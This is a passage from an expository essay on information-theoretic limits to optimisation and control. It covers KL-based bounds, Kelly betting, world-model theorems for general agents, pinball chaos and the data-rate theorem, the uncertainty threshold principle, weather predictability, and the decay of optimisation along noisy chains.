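A version of the theorem that measures distance from a goal avoids several of these problems. Let G be the distribution of outcomes that the optimiser wants, and let P(·|x) be the distribution that its policy produces when the state is x. Define the loss L as the average of D(G‖P(·|x)) over states. If the goal is certain success, L is the average of log(1/probability of success), which is zero only if the policy succeeds in every state.

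Let L_blind be the lowest loss of any blind policy from the *same* starting distribution. Then, in nats,

L_blind − L ≤ I(X;A) + c√L,

where c = √(E[(ln p(X))²]/2) + 4√I(X;A). This value of c is not the smallest possible, but it is simple to prove. The proof compares the policy with a blurred copy of itself, which takes each action equally often overall but ignores the state.

The blurred copy is blind, so its loss is at least L_blind. Averaged over states, the KL divergence between the original policy's actions and the blurred copy's is exactly I(X;A). The divergence between their outcomes can't be larger, because the same dynamics turn actions into outcomes for both. If the original policy meets the goal perfectly, its outcome distribution is G, so the blurred copy's loss is at most I(X;A). If it falls short, its outcome distribution differs slightly from G, and the resulting error is at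 most c√L.

The inequality would be false without the correction. The best blind courier flips a coin between the two sets of clothes and has a loss of 1 bit. The courier who dresses correctly 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01 bits. This is an improvement of 0.99 bits, which is more than the 0.92 bits of information that the choice of clothes carries about the weather.

A repair problem illustrates how much stronger this version can be. A service has one of six equally likely faults, and an engineer has five possible repairs. One repair fixes either of two faults, each of the others fixes a different one of the remaining four, and a wrong repair changes nothing. An engineer who always picks the right repair removes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy.

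In the original theorem, the blind baseline can be calculated for a service that has a one-in-three chance of working and the same chance of having each of the two faults that share a repair. Applying that repair removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy without any diagnosis, so the theorem implies only that the engineer uses at least 1 bit of information. In the goal version, the best blind policy for the actual faults tries the shared repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is 2.25 bits, so the engineer must use at least 2.25 bits, which is exactly the mutual information between the fault and the engineer's choice of repair.

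### A password that unlocks a million bits

One bit of observation can seem to give an optimiser far more control than these theorems allow. Suppose a random 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million-bit message. The optimiser submits a password guess and a message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right, and a string of zeros otherwise.

Control here means the ability to bring about whichever outcome the optimiser happens to want. A natural measure is the largest possible mutual information between a randomly assigned goal and the outcome. Suppose a random 50-bit password unlocks control over a million bits of the outcome. An optimiser that doesn't know the password guesses it correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it has about a billionth of a bit of control. If it observes the 50 bits of the password, its control rises to a million bits.

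| Password bits known | Control over the outcome, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 40 | 980 |
| 49 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 |

Each further bit doubles the probability of a correct guess and so doubles the control. The last bit adds half a million.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their theorem concerns the entropy of the outcome, which measures how predictable the outcome is for one fixed goal. Suppose that a million random bits are stored behind the lock and that a correct guess overwrites them with the message. An optimiser that knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy. A blind policy can do the same if the password is a fixed string that it always enters, and B includes that case. The theorem therefore allows a drop of 1,000,050 bits, and the optimiser stays within that limit. In the theorem's terms, the million bits come from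 the lock's dynamics, and the optimiser needs the password to use them.

The probability of success is a third quantity, and it has a limit of its own. If no blind policy succeeds with a probability above b, then an optimiser that succeeds with a probability q above b needs

I(X;A) ≥ q log₂(q/b) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − b)].

This follows from the same comparison with a blurred copy. To open the lock with certainty, the optimiser needs all 50 bits. To open it 10% of the time, it needs only about 4.5 bits of mutual information. A spy who learns the entire password with probability 10% and otherwise guesses has this much. A spy who always learns exactly five bits of the password has slightly more information, but opens the lock only about once in 35 trillion attempts. The amount of information therefore sets only an upper limit on control, and how useful particular bits are depends on how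 they combine.

Noise in the reading also has an uneven effect. If the optimiser reads each of the 50 bits correctly 95% of the time, it keeps about 36 of the 50 bits of information but gets the whole password right only 8% of the time, because a password, like some of the objectives in the previous section, needs every part to be right. That 8% chance still gives the optimiser about 77,000 bits of control, far more than it has without the reading.

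One reply to the password example is that somebody must already have built the channel, connected it to the password check, and arranged for the message to have an effect. Similarly, a switch that opens or closes a thousand doors at once provides just 1 bit of control, because the user can choose between only two arrangements. Both are very specific, but whoever wired the doors to the switch ruled out all the others. A thief who steals the password to a rich player's account in an online game also gains a great deal, but only because the player had already accumulated the wealth.

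A stronger form of the reply counts the optimiser's knowledge of how the lock works as well as of the password. Suppose the world is a tape of 2⁴⁰ bits whose laws can run backwards, so that a lock can only swap blocks of bits, not erase them. A rule that swaps a million pairs of bits when two other bits match needs four addresses for each pair, and each address takes 40 bits. The full rule takes 160 million bits, far more than the million bits it controls, so one-for-one accounting seems safe again.

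However, the rule is repetitive, so a loop that gives the starting addresses and the number of repetitions can describe it in about 180 bits. An optimiser that knows the loop and a 50-bit password therefore gets a million bits of control from about 230 bits of knowledge. The reply is right that getting so much control from so little knowledge depends on how the world happens to be arranged. But it doesn't establish that an optimiser must know as many bits as it controls, and regular laws of nature allow short descriptions of very large effects.

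### Information and the growth of wealth

Repeated betting is a case in which information converts into gains at a fixed rate. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, analysed it in 1956. Suppose a gambler bets on a series of events at even odds, so that a winning stake earns its own amount again, and each forecast is right with probability p. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth every time, the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

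p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f).

The best fraction is f = 2p − 1, which gives a growth rate of 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. If the event is equally likely to go either way before the forecast, 1 − H(p) is also the mutual information between the forecast and the event. At fair odds, each bit of information per bet therefore adds exactly one doubling of wealth per bet.

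A forecast that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. The gambler should stake 20% of their wealth on each bet, and their wealth then doubles about every 34 bets. With forecasts that are right 51% of the time, doubling takes about 3,500 bets. When accuracy is close to 50%, the information in a forecast is roughly proportional to the square of the edge (accuracy minus 50%), so with a tenth of the edge, doubling takes about a hundred times as long.

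Side information can raise the best growth rate by at most its mutual information, and the gain can be smaller. If a winning stake of 1 earns only 0.9, a gambler using the 60% forecast can double their wealth about once every 63 bets. If it earns less than two-thirds, the best stake is zero and the forecast doesn't improve growth. A gambler can also lose the benefit by staking too much. Staking 40% of wealth on each 60% forecast at even odds loses money in the long run.

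The limit applies to the growth rate, which averages the logarithm of wealth, and not to expected money. A gambler who wants to maximise expected money does best by staking everything on every bet. Expected wealth then grows by 20% a bet and reaches nearly 500 times its starting value after 34 bets, while the cautious gambler's wealth roughly doubles. But the chance of avoiding bankruptcy for all 34 bets is about 1 in 35 million. How much 0.03 bits is worth therefore depends on how the optimiser values rare, enormous wins.

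### What a general agent must know about its environment

The results so far concern information about the current state. An optimiser also needs to know how its actions change the state, which in a noisy world means knowing the probabilities of different outcomes. The next question is whether a capable agent could do without this knowledge by relying on habits or random trial and error.

The behaviour of an agent with a single goal has to reflect only a small amount of information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions in which all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that, for any non-constant reward, observing an optimal deterministic policy provides exactly n log m bits about the environment. This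 is because a policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, and by symmetry all mⁿ possible policies are equally likely to be optimal. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy provides 20 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 360 separate probabilities.

An agent that can pursue many goals reflects much more about its environment. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently general agent. Their theorem assumed that the agent acts deterministically and sees the full state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

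The environment in these theorems has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent is δ-optimal if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. The outsider learns about the environment only from the agent's choices.

Suppose the outsider wants to know the probability p that a robot's grip succeeds. The outsider lets the robot choose between succeeding at most k times in the next 20 attempts and succeeding more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these goals. "More than k" is easier when k is small, and "at most k" is easier when k is large. If p = 0.35, an optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between k = 6 and k = 7. The outsider divides 6, the last value before the switch, by 20 and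 gets an estimate of 0.30. A δ-optimal robot with δ = 0.2 might switch slightly earlier or later, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35.

For agents that may act randomly, Cifuentes proves that the error of an estimate from n attempts is at most

√(2p(1 − p)Λ/n) + 2Λ/(3n) + 1/n,

where Λ = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]. With p = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, this guarantees an estimate within 0.23 for 20 attempts and within 0.023 for 1,000. The agent must be good at long goals for the guarantee to apply, since the goals for n attempts have up to 2n + 1 steps.

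The theorem requires δ to be below ½ because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always achieves at least half the best possible probability, and its choices reveal nothing about p. An agent that always achieves more than half can still randomise, but it must learn the probabilities. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be good at every long goal. For deterministic agents, choices between two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

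Surprisingly, the extension to partly observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof depends on how the theorem defines goals. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and try the right action as often as necessary. Its chance of success then depends only on p, so only its first move requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

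Cifuentes acknowledges that both features matter. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing how they change. A penalty for taking longer might also make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be an optimal way to reach a distant state. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much an agent with deadlines must know about a partly hidden environment.

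## Whether feedback can keep up with growing disturbances

An optimiser that acts repeatedly can correct earlier errors, but only before they grow too large. Pinball is a simple test case. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated that nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than about 12 bounces. He concluded that chaos limits how skilled any player can be, however intelligent.

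### The pinball calculation

Heninger simplifies the game to three round discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has radius R = 2 cm, and the gaps between discs are L = 5 cm wide. The ball moves at a constant speed, and the aim is to keep it bouncing among the discs for as long as possible.

Suppose that two possible paths of the ball run parallel towards a disc, a tiny distance d apart.

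1. They meet the disc at points where the angle of its surface differs by at least d/R.
2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. The next disc is at least L away, and by then the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5d.

Twelve bounces therefore multiply the uncertainty by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to at least 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only 8 or 9 bounces, because 5⁸ is about 390,000 and 5⁹ is about 2 million.

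The factor of 5 is a lower bound, since Heninger ignores initial uncertainty about the ball's direction. For a ball that travels straight back and forth between two discs, including that uncertainty gives a growth factor of about 6.9. An atom-sized error then reaches the size of a disc after about 10 bounces.

Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more accurately than the width of an atom. That seems too strict for such a heavy object. If an 80-gram ball takes a twentieth of a second to reach the next disc, the uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would take about 22 bounces to grow to the size of a disc. Heat makes the ball and discs jitter by much more than this, so a practical limit near the width of an atom is still plausible. The exact figure matters little, because making the error ten million times smaller adds only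 ten bounces.

### Prediction without intervention

Heninger infers a limit on performance from the limit on prediction, arguing that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics replied that predicting a ball nobody touches is a different task from controlling one. In Heninger's model, the player acts only once, at the launch.

Both sides appeal to how experts play pinball. Heninger describes professionals who catch the ball on a flipper and aim it carefully up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. Heninger thinks this shows people developing their skill where the world is predictable, while his critics think it shows that a player can keep scoring without being able to predict 12 chaotic bounces.

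The critics are right that Heninger's calculation doesn't show how many points a player can collect, since the player can avoid the discs or act again when the ball comes back. However, it does limit how far a player can achieve the goal that Heninger set. A player who isn't allowed to touch the ball while it is among the discs can't plan more than about a dozen bounces, and any further ones are luck.

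The reply also doesn't show that feedback always works. A player who sees the ball poorly or reacts too slowly may still lose it. The amount of feedback needed depends on how fast the errors grow.

### The data-rate theorem

Control theorists have an exact answer for linear systems, in which each step multiplies the deviation from a target by a constant. Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, are among those who proved versions of it, known as the *data-rate theorem*. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, state a simple case:

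x′ = ax + u + w,

where x is the deviation, a is the growth factor, u is the correction and w is a random disturbance of limited size. If |a| is above 1, a controller can keep x within bounds if and only if it receives more than log₂|a| bits of observation per step.

The reason is easiest to see by following the range of values that x might have. Let the width of this range be Δ. An observation of R bits can divide the range into 2^R equal parts and tell the controller which part contains x, which leaves a width of Δ/2^R. The dynamics then stretch this by a factor of a, and the disturbance adds its own width W. The new width is

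Δ′ = aΔ/2^R + W.

The correction u moves the whole range back towards the target but can't narrow it. The width therefore settles only if 2^R is greater than a, so R must exceed log₂ a. For fivefold growth, R must exceed log₂ 5, which is about 2.32.

| Bits observed per step | Width of the range when a = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies by about 2.5 each step |
| 2 | Multiplies by about 1.25 each step |
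| 3 | Settles at 2.7 W |
| 4 | Settles at 1.5 W |
| Unlimited | Settles at W |

The rate has to exceed 2.32 bits per step only on average. Alternating between 2 and 3 bits is enough, because every two steps multiply the range by 25 and the observations divide it by 32.

Ranade and Sahai also explain the theorem in terms of binary digits. Multiplying a number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left. If x grows fourfold at each step, each step makes two more digits large enough to matter, and the controller has to know both to cancel them.

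When a system can deviate in several independent directions, the feedback must carry more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the growth factors greater than 1. A system with growth factors of 5, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 3.32 bits per step. The third direction needs none, since errors in it die out without correction.

### Steering the ball at every bounce

The theorem explains both sides of the pinball dispute. Placing the ball with atomic precision gives about 28 bits of information about its position relative to the size of a disc. Each bounce uses up 2.32 bits, so the information runs out after about 12 bounces. A player who observes and steers at every bounce gets new information each time, and can keep the ball in play indefinitely if it exceeds 2.32 bits per bounce.

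Applying a linear theorem to pinball requires some assumptions:

- Something can push the ball or shift the table between bounces, which ordinary pinball mostly doesn't allow.
- The push is strong enough to cancel the error, and about as accurate as the measurement.
- Errors stay small compared with the discs, so that each bounce multiplies them by roughly the same factor. (A glancing hit multiplies them by much more.)
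- The controller finishes measuring and pushing before the next bounce.

Feedback needs 2.3 bits of information per bounce if errors grow fivefold, and 2.8 bits if they grow by a factor of 6.9, as they do for a ball moving between two discs. Both are very small amounts. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would be enough. With fivefold growth, its error reaches only half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the camera measures again.

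A controller that corrects less often needs a more accurate sensor. The following table shows how many bounces can pass between corrections before the error exceeds the radius of a disc, again assuming that the error grows fivefold at each bounce.

| Accuracy of each measurement | Bounces between corrections |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| Width of an atom | 11 |

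Correcting after every bounce instead of every sixth bounce therefore makes up for a sensor that is a thousand times less accurate. This is why fast but simple machinery can control processes that nobody can forecast for long. For example, engineers confine the turbulent plasma in fusion experiments with magnetic fields that respond within a fraction of a second, without predicting the plasma's detailed motion.

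### When the effect of an action is random

More observation doesn't always help. The data-rate theorem assumes that a correction has its intended effect, apart from a disturbance whose size doesn't depend on the correction. In some systems, the disturbance grows with the correction. A government that doubles a stimulus programme, for example, also doubles the consequences of misjudging how strongly the economy will respond.

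The simplest model is

x′ = ax + bu,

where b is the strength of the action. It is random and independent at each step, and the controller chooses u before learning b. The controller sees x exactly and knows the mean μ and variance σ² of b. Stability here means *mean-square stability*: the average of x² stays bounded. The condition for it takes four steps to derive.

1. Given x, the average of the next squared deviation is E[(ax + bu)²] = a²x² + 2aμxu + (μ² + σ²)u².
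2. This is a quadratic in u, with its lowest point at u = −aμx/(μ² + σ²).
3. At that point its value is m x², where m = a²σ²/(μ² + σ²).
4. No choice of u does better at any step, so after n steps the average of x² is at least mⁿ times its starting value. If m is above 1, it grows without limit. If m is below 1, the rule in step 2 makes it shrink.

The requirement is therefore

a²σ²/(μ² + σ²) < 1.

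It applies to every controller, however clever, because step 4 doesn't assume a linear rule or a limited memory.

If the standard deviation of b equals its mean, m is a²/2, and a must be below √2, so no controller can contain growth of more than about 41% a step. The best policy makes half the correction that would be right if b always took its mean value. Making the full correction gives a mean-square growth factor of a², the same as doing nothing.

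Performance also worsens as growth approaches the threshold. If an independent disturbance hits the system at every step, the average of x² settles at 1/(1 − m) times the variance of the disturbance. With b as above, this average is 3.6 times the variance at 20% growth and 50 times at 40% growth.

This is a case of the *uncertainty threshold principle*. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that if the parameters of a system are too uncertain, the problem of finding the best policy over an unlimited future has no solution. In a follow-up for economists, Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, let the growth factor a vary randomly as well. If a and b vary independently, m becomes

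var(a) + mean(a)² × σ²/(μ² + σ²).

Randomness in growth therefore adds directly to the total. If var(a) is above 1, no controller can achieve mean-square stability, even when it knows b exactly. But if b is always the same multiple of a, the two kinds of randomness cancel out, and a single rule removes the whole deviation at every step, whatever value a takes.

Ku and colleagues also found that when an optimiser discounts future costs, it can have a best policy that fails to keep the system under control. Suppose the optimiser gives each step's cost 90% of the weight of the step before. A best policy then exists as long as m is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With growth of 45% a step and the same b as before, m is about 1.05, so a best policy exists and its total cost is finite, but the average of x² still grows by at least 5% a step.

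### How much the measure of stability matters

Mean-square stability is a demanding standard when large deviations are rare. Suppose deviations grow fivefold per step, each correction fails 10% of the time, and a successful correction removes the whole deviation. The mean squared deviation is then multiplied by 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 at each step, so it grows without limit. It stays bounded only if corrections fail less than 4% of the time.

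Even so, the system is close to its target 90% of the time. A run of k failures leaves a deviation of about 5^k times the usual disturbance, but has a probability of only 0.1^k. With the same noise and policy, an optimiser that scores a point for each step near the target does well, while one that is penalised by the square of the deviation has an unlimited average loss.

Ranade and Sahai calculated the limits for a family of such standards. They define *control capacity* as the greatest rate, in bits per step, at which a controller can shrink the deviation through an unreliable action when the system itself doesn't grow. A controller can hold a growing system if the capacity exceeds log₂ of its growth factor. For mean-square stability, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²). When the mean μ equals the standard deviation σ, the capacity is half a bit, which gives the same limit of √2 on the growth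 factor.

A weaker standard requires only that the average *logarithm* of the deviation stays bounded. It gives much less weight to rare, enormous deviations. The capacity for this standard is the largest value of

E[−log₂|1 + bd|]

over all constants d, where d is the size of the action relative to the deviation. Suppose b is equally likely to take any value from −0.73 to 2.73, which gives it a mean and standard deviation of 1. The capacity is then about 1.4 bits, so a controller can hold growth of up to about 2.65 times a step.

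Between 1.41 and 2.65, the controller can therefore keep typical deviations within bounds but not their average square. Above 2.65 it can do neither. Ranade and Sahai prove, under mild conditions on the distribution of b, that the probability of the deviation exceeding any fixed bound then tends to 1 under every policy. In this example, the controller can guarantee that the deviation never exceeds a bound only if there is no growth, because b can be positive or negative and the controller can't be sure which way its action will push.

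Random scaling can affect observations instead of actions. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) notes that linear controllers have the same performance limit in both cases. It also gives what it describes as a first proof-of-concept limit for any controller that observes the state through such noise.

### What advance knowledge of an action's effect is worth

These limits apply when the controller acts before it learns b. A controller that knew b exactly could set u = −ax/b and cancel the deviation completely. Ranade and Sahai also give a formula for partial knowledge of b. For the same b, which ranges from −0.73 to 2.73, the formula gives the following limits for mean-square stability.

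| What the controller learns about b before acting | Largest growth factor it can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 |
| Which half of the range contains b | 1.41 |
| Which quarter of the range contains b | 2.55 |
| The exact value | No limit, if actions can be as large as necessary |

The first bit of advance knowledge tells the controller which half of its range b lies in, but this does not improve average performance here. If b lies in the upper half, the controller can remove 93% of the mean-square deviation. If b lies in the lower half, it can remove only 7%, because the action is nearly as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. The average is half, which the controller can achieve without the first bit. Ranade and Sahai noticed that the first bit is worth less than the second in this case, and left the pattern for later work.

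One bit of information about b can also raise the tolerable growth by more than one bit. Suppose b is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2.5 and 3 or between 3.5 and 4. Without further information, a controller can control growth of up to 6.3 times per step. One bit identifying the interval that contains b raises this limit to about 21.8 times, a gain of about 1.8 bits. Ranade and Sahai give a simplified model with binary digits in which the gain is exactly 2 bits.

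In Kelly's betting problem, by contrast, side information cannot raise the growth rate by more than its mutual information with the outcome. Ranade and Sahai attribute the difference to hedging. A gambler can divide money among several outcomes and get partial credit for an uncertain forecast, but a controller has to apply one action to whatever b turns out to be.

### Using chaos to control a system

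Because small errors grow rapidly, small actions can also have large effects. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke used this in their 1990 method for controlling chaos. A chaotic system passes close to many unstable states and cycles that it could stay in if nothing disturbed it. Their controller waits until the system comes close to a chosen one, then makes small adjustments to keep the system there.

Touchette and Lloyd describe the method for the logistic map, x′ = rx(1 − x), which is chaotic for many values of r. At r = 3.9, the value x = 0.744 maps to itself, but each step multiplies a small deviation from it by about 1.9 and switches its sign. The controller can cancel a deviation by changing r by about ten times the deviation. If it can change r by at most 0.05, it can act only when x is within about 0.005 of 0.744, which happens roughly once in a hundred steps. Once it has acted, the deviations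 are so small that r needs hardly any adjustment.

The controller still needs information, and Touchette and Lloyd calculate that each measurement must supply at least as many bits as the smallest *Lyapunov exponent* among the available actions. The Lyapunov exponent is the average number of times a small error doubles per step. This agrees with the data-rate theorem, which says that holding a deviation that grows by a factor of 1.9 per step takes at least 0.93 bits. Touchette and Lloyd treat their figure as a lower bound because the controller in their simulations didn't use the same value of r for every position. They also show that without measurement, adjustments in this chaotic region only act as a further disturbance.

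Small adjustments can control a chaotic system only if the target is a state or cycle that the system could follow by itself and the controller can wait for x to enter the region where it can act. Halving the largest allowed adjustment roughly doubles the wait. Even after x enters that region, a single random disturbance of more than about 0.005 can push it back out.

### Forecasting and steering the weather

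Weather may have a harder limit on prediction than pinball. In pinball, each tenfold gain in precision adds the same number of bounces. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere each gain can add less time than the one before, because small eddies change faster than large ones. On a standard theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large falls by a factor of 0.63 whenever the size of the eddies halves. Starting with ever smaller errors then extends the forecast by

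T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) ≈ 2.7T,

where T is the time for the last doubling. The total is finite even if the initial error is as small as anyone likes. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim questioned this limit in 2025 with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 to make the forecasts match what happened later. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

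However, the adjustment used the later weather that the forecasts were supposed to predict. The result shows that some starting conditions let GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, but a forecaster would have to find them in advance. Part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, about four days into the forecast. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. A model with this fault can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, so the two-week limit remains plausible.

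Other researchers have studied whether small actions could steer the weather. In 2022, Miyoshi and Sun simulated control of Lorenz's three-variable model, whose chaotic path switches between the two wings of a butterfly-shaped figure. Their controller received noisy observations and ran a set of forecasts. When these predicted a switch, it applied a small push to keep the system in the chosen wing. Forecasting further ahead reduced the size of the pushes needed to less than 3% of the observation error, even though the model's path could not be predicted indefinitely.

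Sun, Miyoshi and Richard applied the approach in 2023 to a 40-variable model of conditions around a circle of latitude, and reduced the number of extreme events in 100-year simulations. These experiments are good evidence that a controller can exploit chaos, but weak evidence about real storms. The atmosphere has far more unstable directions than either model, forecasters' models of it are imperfect, and no existing equipment could apply the pushes where and when they were needed.

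### When long forecasts matter

Many decision makers can't influence a disturbance but can adapt to it. Millner and Heyen studied this in 2021 with an economic model of someone who adjusts to a changing environment at a cost. They found that short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, and can be much more valuable, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

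Suppose, as an extreme case, that the best setting for a machine moves up or down by 1 at random each day, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. An operator who must keep today's best setting for the next 20 days loses an average of 10.5 a day. An operator who can reset the machine every morning, knowing only yesterday's best setting, loses 1 a day. A perfect one-day forecast would reduce the second operator's loss to zero, so a 20-day forecast would add nothing.

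Long forecasts become useful again when actions are slow or irreversible. Engineers have to choose the height of a sea wall decades before they know which storms will hit it, whereas a ship can change course as a storm moves.

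## How noise accumulates over distance and how redundancy removes it

An optimiser often acts on a distant target through a series of steps that it can't correct afterwards. A general's order passes through several officers, for example, and a breeder's choice through many generations. If each step adds noise, the effect of the original choice fades unless something along the way removes the errors.

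### Why influence can't grow along a chain

John Wentworth, an agent-foundations researcher, proved in 2022 that bits of optimisation can't increase over a distance. He measures these bits as the KL divergence from the default distribution, which he calls the *reference distribution*. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, tilting the box so that it ends up in one of four takes 2 bits of optimisation. If a later shake makes all 16 slots equally likely again, no bits remain.

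Let X be one stage of a chain and Y the next. Let P be the distribution with the optimiser and Q the reference distribution. The proof has four steps.

1. The KL divergence for the pair (X, Y) equals the divergence for X plus the average divergence for Y once X is known: D(P_XY‖Q_XY) = D(P_X‖Q_X) + E[D(P_Y|X‖Q_Y|X)].
2. The same process turns X into Y with or without the optimiser, so the last term is zero.
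3. The same rule works in the other order: D(P_XY‖Q_XY) = D(P_Y‖Q_Y) + E[D(P_X|Y‖Q_X|Y)].
4. KL divergence is never negative, so D(P_Y‖Q_Y) ≤ D(P_X‖Q_X).

Information theorists call this the *data-processing inequality*. If every state is equally likely by default at every stage, losing bits of optimisation means gaining entropy, and the theorem becomes a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

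The theorem doesn't limit the size of an effect, as the example of the password that unlocks a million bits also shows. If someone types a 1,000-bit command that opens every dam on a river, the flood counts as at most 1,000 bits, because random typing would cause it with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

### What the theorem assumes

Step 2 fails if the optimiser can influence Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose a spy sends a message by an unreliable courier to town A and then on to town B, and also posts a letter straight to B. People in B may then know more about the message than people in A.

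A critic of Wentworth's proof noticed that its diagram allows something similar, because some arrows run from later stages back to earlier ones. In the critic's example, the action affects stage 2, which affects stage 1. If stage 2 copies the action exactly and stage 1 is a noisy copy of stage 2, the number of bits rises from stage 1 to stage 2. Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter in a chain. This is true if each stage contains everything about the action that affects the next stage, but stage 1 in the critic's example doesn't.

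Other critics questioned the reference distribution. One reader illustrated the theorem with an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player can enter 36 million bits in an hour, so anything the player can reliably bring about in that time must already have a probability of at least 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ under random inputs. But a game receives no inputs when nobody is playing it. If "no input" is the reference, pressing a single key has a default probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and the theorem gives no limit. With random inputs, the limit is obvious without the theorem, because every hour-long sequence of inputs already has that probability.

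These objections are correct, but they apply mainly to the number of bits at the start of the chain. The theorem is more informative about what happens along the chain, where noise can reduce even an infinite number of bits to a small number.

### Ten noisy links

Suppose an optimiser sets a bit to 1 when it would otherwise be a fair coin flip. The bit then passes through a series of links, each of which flips it with probability 0.1. Each link multiplies the difference between the chance of a 1 and the chance of a 0 by 0.8. After n links, the bit is 1 with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ.

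| Links | Chance that the bit is still 1 | Bits of optimisation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

When the odds are nearly even, the number of bits is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage, as in Kelly's betting problem, so each further link preserves about 64% of the bits that reach it.

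If the bit is always 0 by default, the optimiser starts with infinitely many bits of optimisation. One noisy link reduces this to 2.5 bits, and ten links reduce it to 0.03.

The loss of expected utility is less severe than the loss of bits. If a final 1 is worth 10 and a final 0 is worth nothing, an optimiser with no influence expects 5, while one that acts through ten links expects 5.54. It keeps 11% of its original advantage of 5 points but less than 1% of its bits. Many such small advantages can add up if the optimiser acts through thousands of separate chains.

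### Correcting errors at each link

The simplest remedy is to send several copies of the bit and take a majority vote. If only the final recipient takes a vote, the optimiser needs about 460 copies to reach 99% reliability over ten links, because each copy is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong when it arrives. If a relay takes a vote after every link and sends out fresh copies of the result, nine copies per link are enough. About 0.93 bits of optimisation then survive, compared with 0.008 for a single copy sent without voting. The relays remove errors before they accumulate but add no bits, so this is consistent with Wentworth's theorem.

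However, repetition is wasteful, because the sender needs ever more copies of each bit to make the error ever smaller. In 1948, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that this isn't necessary. Noise limits the rate of reliable transmission, but at any rate below that limit, the sender can make the error as small as desired.

1. The sender transmits long blocks of n bits, and noise flips about a tenth of each block.
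2. An event with a probability of 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so there are about 2^(0.47n) likely patterns of flips. Each block can therefore arrive as any of about 2^(0.47n) strings.
3. There are 2ⁿ strings in total, which leaves room for about 2^(0.53n) groups of this size with little overlap.
4. If the sender uses only one block from each group, the recipient can tell which block the sender meant. The sender can therefore choose between about 2^(0.53n) messages, or 0.53 bits of message per transmitted bit.

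This figure is the *capacity* of the link. Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, codes with long enough blocks can make the probability of error as small as desired, and that no code can do this at a rate above capacity. A long message therefore needs slightly more than 1.9 transmitted bits per bit of content, whereas nine-fold repetition uses nine and still leaves about one bit in a thousand wrong at each link.

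If relays decode and re-encode the message after each link, the capacity of the whole ten-link chain is still 0.53. If they only pass on what they receive, it falls to 0.008, about 64 times less.

Long code blocks take time to fill and decode, which is a serious drawback if the message is a correction for a growing disturbance. Coding also requires the environment to contain relays that can process the code. Cells have enzymes that check copied DNA, and digital cables have repeaters that restore the signal, but an archer can't put relays along an arrow's path.

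### Relays that also fail

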